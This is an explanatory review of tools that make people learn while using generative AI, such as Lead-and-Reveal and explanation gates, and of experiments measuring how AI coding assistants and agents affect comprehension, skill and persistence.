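# Tools that make people learn while they work with generative AI, and whether they preserve understanding

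## What these tools do and what counts as understanding

Generative AI systems write working code, prose and analysis, and people can use the result without knowing how it works. Some designers have built tools meant to prevent this by showing the AI's output a step at a time, asking the user questions about it, or locking it until the user has explained it. They want users to still be able to judge, repair and extend what the AI produced. Most of the research concerns programming, where researchers can easily test what people know about the code they handed in.

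Suppose a student needs a Python function that checks whether the brackets in a text match up. An AI assistant can produce one in ten lines:

```python
def balanced(text):
    pairs = {")": "(", "]": "[", "}": "{"}
    open_brackets = []
    for ch in text:
        if ch in pairs.values():
            open_brackets.append(ch)
        elif ch in pairs:
            if not open_brackets or open_brackets.pop() != pairs[ch]:
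                return False
    return not open_brackets
```

The function keeps a list of the brackets that are still open. At each closing bracket it takes the latest entry off the list and compares the two. If they always match and the list is empty at the end, the text passes.

An ordinary chatbot prints these lines with some explanation underneath. The student can paste the function into a project within seconds, whether or not they read the explanation. A coding agent, an AI system that edits the user's files itself, adds the function to the right file, and the student clicks to accept the change.

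Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, built a prototype called Lead-and-Reveal that handles such a request differently. The AI generates the whole function, but the student at first sees only a question about the first step, something like "what does the function have to store while it reads the text?" A right answer reveals the line that creates the list, with a note on what that line does. The next question follows, and the student can use the function only once all its lines are revealed. In Trace-and-Predict, from the same team, the student sees the full code at once and steps through its execution on a sample input. At the harder points, the student has to predict a value before going on, such as what the list holds after the function has read "([".

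Both prototypes are walk-throughs, which show AI output one step at a time with an explanation or a question at each step. Their questions are comprehension checks, meaning questions or small tasks about AI output that the user must complete, usually before going on. A check does not need a walk-through. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) advises instructors to make students answer questions about generated code before they copy it. The tutor in *ACE-TA* (2026) requires more of students, who must type each new piece of the program. The software checks the piece for syntax errors, runs it in an isolated environment and compares its logic with a reference solution before showing the next step.

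An explanation gate blocks the use of AI output until the user has explained it well enough. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes one in a code editor. The button that inserts generated code stays locked until the user explains in writing why the code works and a second language model scores the explanation at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. A student who wrote "it goes through the text and checks the brackets" would probably get a 1, because that only restates the code. The student would then get two or three guiding questions and another try.

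All these devices add friction, meaning deliberate delay or effort intended to make the user think before accepting AI output. Some released products have milder versions called learning modes, which teach the user or ask them to contribute as well as completing the task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names ChatGPT's Study Mode and the Learning mode of its own coding agent, Claude Code, as examples. For programmers who work on existing software, *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) proposes a "Comprehension Mode" in which an assistant would show a long solution in segments and have the programmer predict the result of a test before running it.

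### Four outcomes

People who say they understand a piece of AI-written code can mean different things. The table lists four meanings, each with a test that uses the bracket function.

| Outcome | Definition | A test with the bracket function |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Knowing what this particular output contains, what it does and why | What would happen on the text ")" without the words `not open_brackets or`? (The program would crash, because the list has no entry to take off.) |
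| Skill | Being able to do similar work later without AI | Write a function that checks whether the opening and closing tags of a web page match |
| Corrective ability | Being able to find and fix a fault in AI output | The text "(a" suddenly passes. Find out why. (Someone has changed the last line to `return True`.) |
| Calibration | How well people's belief about their own ability matches their measured ability | Rate from 1 to 5 how sure you are that you can write the web-page function, then write it and compare |

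A person can use AI to produce a working program without understanding any of it, so Sankaranarayanan scored participants' programs with twelve automated checks and then tested the participants themselves.

Comprehension is hard to measure because everyone ends up with different code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model write up to twelve questions about each participant's own program. Half the questions test recall, such as which of the listed functions exist in the participant's file, or which of two snippets that do the same job is theirs. The others ask about purpose and consequences, such as what a function is for, or how the web page would behave if one name in the code changed. Participants could not look at their code during the quiz, apart from the snippets in the questions. To check that the wrong answers weren't obvious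 to someone unfamiliar with the code, the team had two students try twelve questions without seeing it, and they did worse than random guessing.

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), by contrast, the code stayed on the screen during the quiz. Participants answered four multiple-choice questions per piece of code, on maintenance, summary, mental execution and structure, and a limit of two to three minutes discouraged them from rereading all of it. Both quizzes are called tests of comprehension, but this one depends much more on quick reading and the earlier one on memory, so a person could easily do well on one and poorly on the other.

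Measuring skill requires an unaided test, which people take without the AI after they have worked with it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues set new programming tasks with nearly the same structure as the practice tasks. Participants started from an empty editor in the first study and filled in three to five missing lines in the second, which is much easier to attempt. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had programmers work with a code library that was new to them, then quizzed them on it without AI. They chose questions that test the knowledge needed to supervise AI. Debugging questions test whether people can tell that AI-written code is wrong and why it fails, reading questions test whether they can verify it before release, and conceptual questions test whether they can judge if it uses the library as intended. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because a web search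 or a query to an AI easily fixes syntax errors. Their quiz therefore measures the knowledge underlying skill, not the ability to produce a program.

Comprehension and skill come apart in both directions. A beginner may follow every line of the bracket function and still get nowhere with the web-page version. An experienced programmer who could write the function from memory may accept the AI's version unread, and then be unable to tell a colleague what it does with angle brackets. (It ignores them.)

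Some tests mix the two. Balepur and colleagues also asked participants to add features to the program they had just submitted, with no coding agent and only a chatbot that gave short generic snippets. This is close to what programmers do at work, but the score depends partly on the code the AI produced earlier. Adding features to a clean, complete program is easier than adding them to a half-finished one, however well the participant understands it.

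Sankaranarayanan tested corrective ability with a planted fault. After participants had built a web application for choosing courses, the experimenter switched off the AI and changed each participant's code so that it no longer waited for the database to reply. A course would appear in the timetable but vanish when the user reloaded the page. Participants had thirty minutes to repair this, and the study recorded whether they succeeded and how long they took. Here too, a person can pass one test and fail another. Someone may explain a working function well but not know where to look when given only a symptom, while a patient programmer can sometimes trace a fault through code she has never seen by printing out values until one looks wrong.

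The participants in that experiment knew there was a fault to find. At work nobody tells people about a fault, and they may fail much earlier, by never looking for one. This is called over-reliance, which means accepting AI output that one should have rejected or checked. Shen and Tamkin use the term more narrowly, for human decisions that follow an AI's mistaken ones. A repair test is poor evidence about over-reliance because participants already suspect a fault when it starts.

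Calibration matters because people decide how much to check partly by how well they think they understand. Kazemitabaar and colleagues worry about an "illusion of learning", in which learners read a finished solution and believe they could write it themselves. In their second study, they asked participants how confident they were of writing, modifying or extending similar code without AI, and correlated the answers with later scores. Balepur and colleagues likewise compared measured results with participants' agreement with statements such as "I understand how my code works". Calibration is independent of ability, so a beginner who expects to fail and does fail is well calibrated. A correlation measures calibration only partly, because it shows whether more confident people are more able but would stay high if everybody overrated themselves by the same amount.

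### Why the question matters now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Claude Code came out as a research preview. The figure is self-reported and counts lines merged to production that Anthropic's own software can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the software misses some lines. Anthropic also makes and sells the tool, so its share is no guide to an ordinary firm's. But Anthropic has also reported that the share of projects with some coding-agent activity on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, more than doubled after late 2025, though the agents may do very little in those projects.

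People remain responsible for this code. Anthropic says its engineers now direct and review where they used to type, and human review has become a bottleneck there. Shen and Tamkin argue that this supervision works only if the supervisors can read code and recognise errors, and that it gets harder as AI systems become more capable and people's grasp of code weakens. Experiments have found that AI help can lower comprehension.

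A lack of understanding tends to cause problems only later. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) uses "comprehension debt" to describe code that students accept without understanding and that works until somebody has to change it. Sankaranarayanan prefers "epistemic debt" and distinguishes it from technical debt, the programmer's name for shortcuts that make software harder to maintain. A colleague can find technical debt in the code, but epistemic debt is a gap in the developer's understanding that a working program doesn't reveal.

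AI already does some of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. The company estimates in retrospect that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which leaves most of them for someone else to catch. Balepur and colleagues give other reasons to understand one's code: AI may be unavailable during an outage or off limits for confidential work, programmers have to explain their work to others, and someone has to stop an agent that is about to delete a database. They grant that someone building a website for fun may not need to understand its code. The case for understanding is strongest where a person has to answer for the code, and it would weaken if automated review became so good that human review added nothing.

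### Four statistical terms

Random assignment means chance decides which participants get which tool, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Without it, people who ask an AI many follow-up questions might score higher simply because they were already more curious.

Cohen's d measures effect size. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within the groups. If one group averages 70 points and the other 60, with a standard deviation of 20, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

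The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the tool had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The more comparisons they make, the more likely they are to get a low p-value by luck. Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared seven techniques with an ordinary assistant, so they divided the threshold by seven and required p to be below about 0.007.

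Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. Shen and Tamkin had 26 people in each group, as did Sankaranarayanan. With groups of that size and the usual significance threshold, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a large effect (d = 0.8) but only about a 42% chance of detecting a medium one. The first study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues divided 82 people among eight groups, and with ten or eleven people in a group, the chance of detecting a medium effect falls below 20%. A non-significant result from groups that small is therefore weak evidence that a tool has no effect. Small studies that do reach significance tend to overstate the effect, because only an unusually large difference passes the threshold. Shen and Tamkin allowed for this by assuming half the effect seen in their pilot when they planned the size of their main study.

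## Why answering questions might build understanding: theory and older experiments

The designers of these tools took most of their ideas from research much older than generative AI. Sankaranarayanan justifies the explanation gate with findings about memory and self-explanation, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues used a theory of classroom learning to help sort their techniques. The older experiments used word lists, short texts and physics problems, so they support some features of the AI tools much better than others.

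### Producing, recalling and explaining

In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) asked whether people remember a word better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. Some of their students got cards with two words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw only "rapid" and the letter f, and had to supply a synonym. Nearly all of them produced the intended word, so both groups had the same words to remember. In all five experiments, students remembered words better when they had produced them. In the last experiment, 24 students went through 66 rhyming pairs five times, producing half of the second words and reading the other half. On average, they recalled 68% of the second words they had produced and 61% of those they had read.

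Seven points is a modest gain, and it may be an overestimate. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) describe the effect as very robust, but their experiments suggest that it looks larger than it is when the same people both produce and read words, as participants did here. In the reading notes *Generation effect*, Matuschak quotes a later finding that people who produce a whole list often recall no more of it than people who read a whole list, and sometimes less. Producing each item seems to disrupt memory for the order of the items, which could matter for code, since much of its meaning depends on order. Slamecka and Graf also found, in a recognition test, that producing a word improved memory for that word but not for the word printed beside it. A user who has to supply one line of a function might therefore remember that line but not the lines around it.

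Recalling something one has already read has a larger effect. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students then reread one passage and wrote down what they remembered of the other, without any feedback. They took a final test after five minutes, two days or a week.

| Time of final test | Recalled after reading twice | Recalled after reading once and writing it down from memory |
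|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

The advantage of rereading had reversed within two days. A second experiment, with 180 students, showed a sharper contrast. One group read a passage for four periods, about 14 times in all. Another read it for one period, about three times, and then spent three periods recalling it. A week later the reading group remembered 40% and the recall group 61%, a very large difference (d = 1.26). Yet the reading group had been more confident of remembering the passage, rating their confidence at 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.0 for the recall group. This is close to the "illusion of learning" that worries Kazemitabaar and colleagues. However, the students in these experiments recalled the passage with the text out of sight. A comprehension check that leaves the code on the screen requires much less recall,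 so the testing effect is weaker support for that kind of check.

A check on code more often asks for an explanation. In 1989 Michelene Chi and her colleagues had eight college students study worked physics examples and say aloud what they understood. The four who later scored highest on problems (82% correct) had given about 15 explanations per example, and the other four (46%) about three. Better students may simply explain more, so the team next required some students to explain. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) compared 14 eighth-graders who had to explain each sentence of a 101-sentence text on blood circulation as they read it with ten who read the text twice. The explainers' scores rose by 32 percentage points between the first test and the second, and the readers' by 22. On the harder questions, which required pupils to infer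 things that the text left out, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

The second reading was meant to even out the time, but the explainers still took two hours and five minutes on average and the readers an hour and six minutes. The experimenter also asked the explainers 22 extra questions about what parts of the system are for. With so few pupils and such a difference in time, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from explaining rather than from the additional hour.

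Chi and colleagues counted a statement as an explanation only if it went beyond the text, a rule that is useful for anyone designing a gate. For example, one pupil read that the septum divides the heart into two sides and concluded that it keeps the blood from getting mixed up. This counted as an explanation, but a paraphrase would not have. All the pupils who produced many such inferences ended up with a correct picture of the circulation, while many of the others did not. Sankaranarayanan's scoring scale similarly fails answers that only restate the code. Explaining may also improve calibration. *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect* (VanLehn, Jones and Chi, 1992) notes that students who explain examples to themselves also judge their own understanding more accurately. These students chose to explain, so a gate that forces people to explain may not have the same effect.

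The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for obstacles that lower performance during practice but improve it later. Matuschak's *Desirable difficulties, after Bjork* lists some of his examples, such as mixing different kinds of task and giving feedback less often. Recall practice follows the same pattern in Roediger and Karpicke's table, where it was six points behind after five minutes and 14 points ahead after a week.

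### Ranking engagement and dividing up effort

In 2014 Chi and Ruth Wylie ranked four ways of engaging with material by how much learning they expected from each. From most to least, the levels are interactive, constructive, active and passive, which give the framework its name, ICAP. Someone who just reads the bracket function is passive. Someone who copies it out or highlights lines is active, because they handle the material but add nothing to it. A constructive learner produces something that is not in the code, such as an explanation of why the list must be empty at the end. Interactive learners do this in a dialogue where each partner builds on what the other says.

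Kazemitabaar and colleagues placed their techniques on this scale, and also sorted them by whether the learner has to act before or after the code appears. They admit the placement is partly subjective. A student who replies "a loop?" to an AI tutor and waits for the next hint is constructing very little, even though the chat looks interactive. ICAP ranks visible behaviour, and a person can type out code with or without thinking hard about it.

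Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, starts from the small capacity of working memory, where people hold whatever they are thinking about at the moment. Its adherents divide mental effort into three kinds of load:

- Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material itself. In the bracket function, it is the idea that the bracket opened last has to close first.
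- Extraneous load comes from the way people meet the material, for example through confusing syntax or a badly configured editor.
- Germane load is the effort of building schemas, the organised knowledge in long-term memory that lets an experienced programmer recognise a familiar pattern where a beginner sees ten separate lines.

Sankaranarayanan argues that experts use tools to remove extraneous load, which leaves more attention for the problem. Because beginners cannot yet tell syntax from logic, they hand both to the AI, skip the intrinsic load as well, and never build the schema. This is plausible, but the theory gives designers little help in advance, because they can label the effort of answering a question germane (it helps students learn) or extraneous (it doesn't) only after seeing the results.

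Kirschner, in *Offloading?*, makes a related distinction between offloading and outsourcing. Writing down intermediate results while solving a problem is offloading, because the paper stores the numbers while the person keeps thinking. Asking an AI to write code outsources the thinking itself, whereas asking it to criticise one's own draft leaves the work with the writer. He argues that skills grow through practice, so people who routinely outsource a kind of thinking get worse at it or never learn it.

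His post is an essay without data on AI, and the distinction between tools that leave the thinking to the user and tools that outsource it is less clear than he suggests. He puts calculators in the first group, then later uses them as an example of outsourcing. Whether outsourcing matters depends on what the person wanted to learn. A biologist who has an AI write a one-off script for a chart loses little she cares about, while a programming student who does the same may miss what the exercise was meant to teach. Network for Quality Digital Education's *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (2026) focuses on the second case, in which students outsource the work that would have given them the knowledge for later learning. A trial by André Barcaui is consistent with this concern. As Imperial College London's *The Humanity Stat* describes it, 120 undergraduates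 studied with or without ChatGPT, and on a surprise test 45 days later the ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%. The trial did not include a version of ChatGPT that questioned its users, so it doesn't show whether questions would have closed the gap.

### People who only monitor

People who already have a skill can also lose it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued this about operators in automated industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Watching gives no practice in controlling the plant, so the operator's manual skill fades. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. But the system tends to fail in unusual situations, where the operator needs more skill than in ordinary running. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) presents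 this as Bainbridge's first irony, that the more advanced the control system is, the more may depend on the human operator.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, which their successors would not have done. Senior programmers who now review AI-written code are in a similar position. However, she argued from industrial experience and reported no experiment of her own, and programmers usually have more time to study a fault than an operator whose plant is overheating. Her remedy was for operators to control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or to practise on a simulator. By analogy, programmers who want to stay able to repair code should sometimes repair it themselves, and answering questions about it may be a poor substitute.

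### When effort is wasted

Bjork (2016) writes in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* that having to produce an answer helps only learners who know enough to succeed at it. For anyone else, the difficulty is undesirable. A student in the first week of a programming course, for example, could only guess what the bracket function has to store.

Guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who already know the material, which educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Experts have to read the guidance and fit it to what they already know, which takes effort and teaches them nothing. Sankaranarayanan concedes that the explanation gate might be purely extraneous load for experienced programmers, and suggests that future versions should require less of users as they improve. A tool with one fixed level of difficulty will probably suit only some of its users.

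Explaining can have drawbacks even for learners at the right level. *Eliciting explanations* (2016) points to a growing number of studies in which prompts to self-explain improved some aspects of learning and reduced others. Explaining also takes time that learners could have spent on a second example.

### Four predictions for AI tools

1. Users who commit to an answer before they see the output will learn more than users who answer afterwards. The generation effect points this way, but it is the least secure of the four predictions. Slamecka and Graf compared producing with reading, and Roediger and Karpicke's students gained a lot from recall that came after reading. The word-pair students also drew on words they had known for years, and typically got 93% or more of them right. One should expect an advantage only where users have a fair chance of answering correctly.

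2. The benefits will show more on a delayed unaided test than at once. Roediger and Karpicke support this directly, and it means that a study which tests people minutes after practice may understate what a tool does. Their comparison group had read the text again with care, however. Someone who accepts AI code without reading it starts so far behind that questions could well help immediately too.

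3. Users will dislike the effort. University of Sydney's *How AI steals our thinking and how to steal it back* cites a Harvard study in which students who worked actively on problems learned more than students who heard polished lectures, but felt that they had learned less. Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite experiments on AI advice in which people gave lower ratings to designs that made them think first. Dislike isn't inevitable, though: Roediger and Karpicke's students found the passage less interesting when they only reread it than when they also had to recall it.

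4. Experts will gain less than novices. This follows from expertise reversal if the gain in question is learning. Experts may still need something that makes them look. Sankaranarayanan cites a field experiment with 758 management consultants, in which those who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right. A check could prevent some of those errors without teaching the consultants anything.

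### What theory cannot settle

The experiments on memory and explanation all used short, correct material that somebody had chosen beforehand and that stayed the same. AI output is often long and changeable, and it often contains errors.

Chi's pupils needed about 74 seconds per sentence to read and explain their text. At that pace, a programmer would need over ten hours for a 500-line change, which a coding agent can write in minutes. Sentences and lines of code are not equivalent, but clearly no tool can ask about everything, and the older research offers no rule for choosing which few lines to ask about. The output also changes with each request. Roediger and Karpicke's students were tested on the passage they had practised, whereas an agent may rewrite a function the day after the user has learned how it works. The user then needs to understand the principle behind the function, but the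 experiments on recall did not measure whether people could apply what they remembered to something new. Because the questions have to change with the code, an AI usually has to write them, and no teacher has checked them.

Errors in the AI's output raise a harder problem. Chi and colleagues think that explaining helps because learners notice conflicts between the text and their own beliefs, and then revise the beliefs. That is good if the text is right. If the AI's code is wrong, explaining it could expose the fault or lead the user to invent a reason why the faulty line makes sense. Suppose the bracket function ends with `return True` and a gate requires students to explain why it works. One student will notice that nothing checks for brackets that are still open. Another will write that the function has reached the end of the text without finding a mismatch, so the text must be fine. A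 careless judge might accept that explanation because it is fluent and describes cause and effect.

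## What people understand when the assistant simply does the work

Whether questions and gates are worthwhile depends partly on how much understanding people lose with an ordinary assistant, which several teams have measured. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the usual result is that AI can raise performance immediately, but later performance without it stays flat or falls. The outcome varies considerably with how people work with the AI, and in one set of experiments people were better off after practicing with it.

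### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin built their experiment around Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a database. Their 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the group as mostly junior.

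After a short warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes for two coding exercises. They first wrote a timer that prints a line every second while other functions run, and then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and would write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. They knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers also told them to work as fast as possible and paid everyone the same $150.

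The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67% (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). The AI group spent about 23 minutes on the exercises and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The assistant helped people finish, since four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second exercise and nobody with it did.

Anthropic reports that the AI group scored "17% lower", but this is a difference of 17 percentage points, between averages of 67% without AI and 50% with it. The AI group's score was about a quarter lower than the other group's. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 of the 27 points, or 15.4 percentage points. This is slightly smaller, but it would fit a chart in Anthropic's account that shows an average nearer 65% without AI. A reasonable summary is a gap of 15 to 17 percentage points.

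The estimate is also rough. By a standard calculation, a d of 0.74 with groups of this size is compatible with a true effect from about 0.2 to 1.3. The last pilot, with 20 people, had produced a d of 1.7, more than twice as large. The pilot's larger effect may not be entirely due to chance, because the researchers added hints on ordinary Python syntax between the two studies, after people without AI had lost time on problems unrelated to Trio.

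The two groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this breakdown in advance, but they plausibly explain it by the number of errors people ran into during the exercises, typically three without AI and one with it. Some of these errors teach people about the library. If a programmer forgets the keyword `await` when calling an asynchronous function, for example, Python warns that the call was never awaited, and the programmer has to work out what `await` is for. The quiz tested this knowledge, which people whose code worked the first time had not needed to learn.

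### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. The counts for these patterns add up to 24 of the 26 users.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
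| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to check or repair their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as people without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33% (both averages are weighted by group size). Most AI users showed some interest in the material. Of the 25 with a recording, 21 asked for at least one explanation and the other four asked only for code.

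People chose their own pattern of using the assistant, and Anthropic says that the analysis shows no causal link between patterns and scores, so the table can't be read as advice on how to use one. For example, the people in the bottom row, who kept asking the AI to repair their code, were the slowest and scored the lowest, perhaps because they were lost from the start. The 86% at the top comes from only two people. To learn whether requiring an explanation helps, researchers have to assign the requirement at random, as Sankaranarayanan did with the explanation gate.

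The recordings also give some reason to doubt that retyping the AI's code helps people understand it. Nine people pasted the code and nine retyped it. Those who retyped it took longer, but their quiz scores were not notably different. If a tutor that makes students type every piece of a program teaches them something, the benefit probably comes from its checks.

### Building a program with an agent

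People who use a chat window still have to write a request and move the answer into their own file. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes of the session on their queries. Coding agents require less of people, so Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning further.

Balepur and colleagues tested an agent, but they measured how well people understood the finished program, whereas Shen and Tamkin measured knowledge of a library. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a web version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a whole row or column. Half the students had an agent that edited their files, showed them each change to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of a few lines, so they had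 to write the game themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

The experiment by Balepur and colleagues had no group working without AI, because people in such groups often use it anyway. It compares two kinds of AI help, one of which leaves the writing to the user. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about a quarter still did after sterner instructions.

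The students did not know that a quiz on their program would follow. It had 12 questions on each student's own files, three of each type in the table below. A question about consequences might show the line that holds the game's status message and ask what would happen if its identifier changed there and nowhere else. (The message would never update.)

| Type of question | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot | Cohen's d |
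|---|---|---|---|
| Select the names that exist in your files | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Pick your own code out of two equivalent snippets | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a piece of your code is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Say what would happen if it changed | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The four rows average about 67% for the agent group and 84% for the chatbot group, and Balepur and colleagues report an overall d above 0.80 (p < 0.002). The most striking result is in the second row, where agent users scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two snippets, so they barely recognised the code they had just submitted. But that row is also the weakest measure of understanding, since people naturally remember what they typed and may understand code whose exact wording they have forgotten. The gap on questions about what a piece of code was for is harder to dismiss, because agent users got nearly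 four in ten of them wrong even though the code was in front of them.

As the last row shows, however, the agent group did just as well at predicting the effect of a change. The researchers suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaves but not how the code produces that behaviour. Both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong, so the questions can't have been very easy. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would mean that people can supervise an agent's work by how the website behaves without being able to find their way around the code.

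Agent users also had more code to remember. Their main file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, because the agent had completed more of the requirements. The researchers controlled for the accuracy of each student's first program to check whether this explained the gap, and the agent group's comprehension was still significantly lower.

### Extending the program without the agent

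In the second half of the session, Balepur and colleagues gave the students 20 minutes to add three features to their own game: a win for occupying all four corners, red and blue symbols, and a reset button. Everyone now had the limited chatbot. Only 16% said afterwards that they had expected a task like this.

In a model that adjusted for background knowledge, the former agent users met about four percentage points more of the requirements than the chatbot users. The 95% confidence interval (a range of values that fit the data reasonably well) ran from 16 points fewer to 24 points more. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that either group did better, or that they did equally well, because the interval includes sizeable differences in both directions.

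The same model suggests that starting from a more complete program raised agent users' scores on the extension task by about 18 points, while understanding it less well lowered them by about 20. This fits what some of them wrote. One said that the comments made it easy to see where new features belonged, but that not having reviewed the code made the whole much harder to grasp. These two figures are less firm than the quiz result because the researchers assigned only the tool at random, and students with better comprehension may have extended their programs more successfully for other reasons, such as persistence.

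Among chatbot users, those who knew more about web programming at the outset wrote better first programs. Among agent users, background knowledge made no clear difference to the quality of the program, but it still predicted how well they understood the program. This matters to anyone who judges students or job applicants by their finished programs.

### Does careful review help?

Some agent users didn't look at the proposed changes and just sent their next request, which accepted the changes automatically. Many clicked a button that accepted everything at once, and a few accepted each file separately.

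| Review habit | Students who did this | Average comprehension | Average background score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the next request, accepting automatically | 6 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| Edited or rejected changes | 15 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Accepted all files at once | 20 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 0.777 | 0.714 |

A student who did several of these things appears in several rows. Even the seven who accepted files one by one scored below the chatbot group's average of about 0.84. Balepur and colleagues conclude that reviewing, in its present form, may never replace writing for this purpose. Seven people are too few to support that conclusion, especially since clicking on each file doesn't prove that they read it. These seven also knew more to begin with. The order of the rows stayed much the same when the researchers adjusted for background, but here too they had not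 assigned the habits.

Students' prompts mattered in a similar way. The 25 of 27 students who at some point copied the task's requirements into the agent's prompt averaged 0.654, while the nine who translated requirements into technical terms averaged 0.743. The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged only 0.635, whereas people who asked for explanations in Shen and Tamkin's experiment scored high.

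### They knew, and preferred the agent anyway

Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did. Across both groups, students who said they understood their code tended to score higher on the quiz, and these ratings explained about a third of the variation in scores. Part of this relationship reflects the difference between the groups, but it is still evidence against the idea that AI users always overestimate what they know. Shen and Tamkin's AI users also reported learning less than the others did, and one wrote that they had become lazy.

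Despite this awareness, students who used the agent found it more helpful and less tiring, and preferred it for future work. Chatbot users also preferred the agent for new tasks, rating it 3.9 out of 5 and their own chatbot 2.7, but they rated the option of switching between the two highest, at 4.1. They had not used the agent in the experiment, but participants had on average 16 months' experience of coding with AI and presumably knew what an agent could do.

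Some students didn't think they had lost anything. One asked why anybody should learn this if the AI can build it. Balepur and colleagues treat such answers as a design problem, because users will avoid a tool that protects their understanding if they don't see why they need to understand. The students' preference may also have been reasonable, since they earned course credit for taking part and would never need zic-zac-zoe again.

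### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) studied simpler tasks with many more people. The researchers recruited 1,222 adults online for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each, one group practised with a GPT-5 assistant that had been given every problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Pay did not depend on the answers, and participants could click a button to skip a problem, which the researchers counted as giving up.

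| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI / without AI | Skipped after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is almost certainly too large. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped everyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass this filter by asking it for answers. Together with an attention check, the filter removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only six of the 191 with AI, so the comparison group ended up with fewer people who were weak at fractions. Liu and colleagues point this out, and in the second version they based the exclusions on a test everyone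 took before the practice began. The gap shrank to six points (d = 0.20, p = 0.02), so this is the best estimate for fractions.

In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in solving. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so a good part of the lower scores may come from people who stopped trying rather than people who tried and failed. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive, and that people who haven't struggled alone don't find out what they can do. The experiments didn't test either idea. Annoyance at losing the assistant could produce the same result, and it might wear off within minutes.

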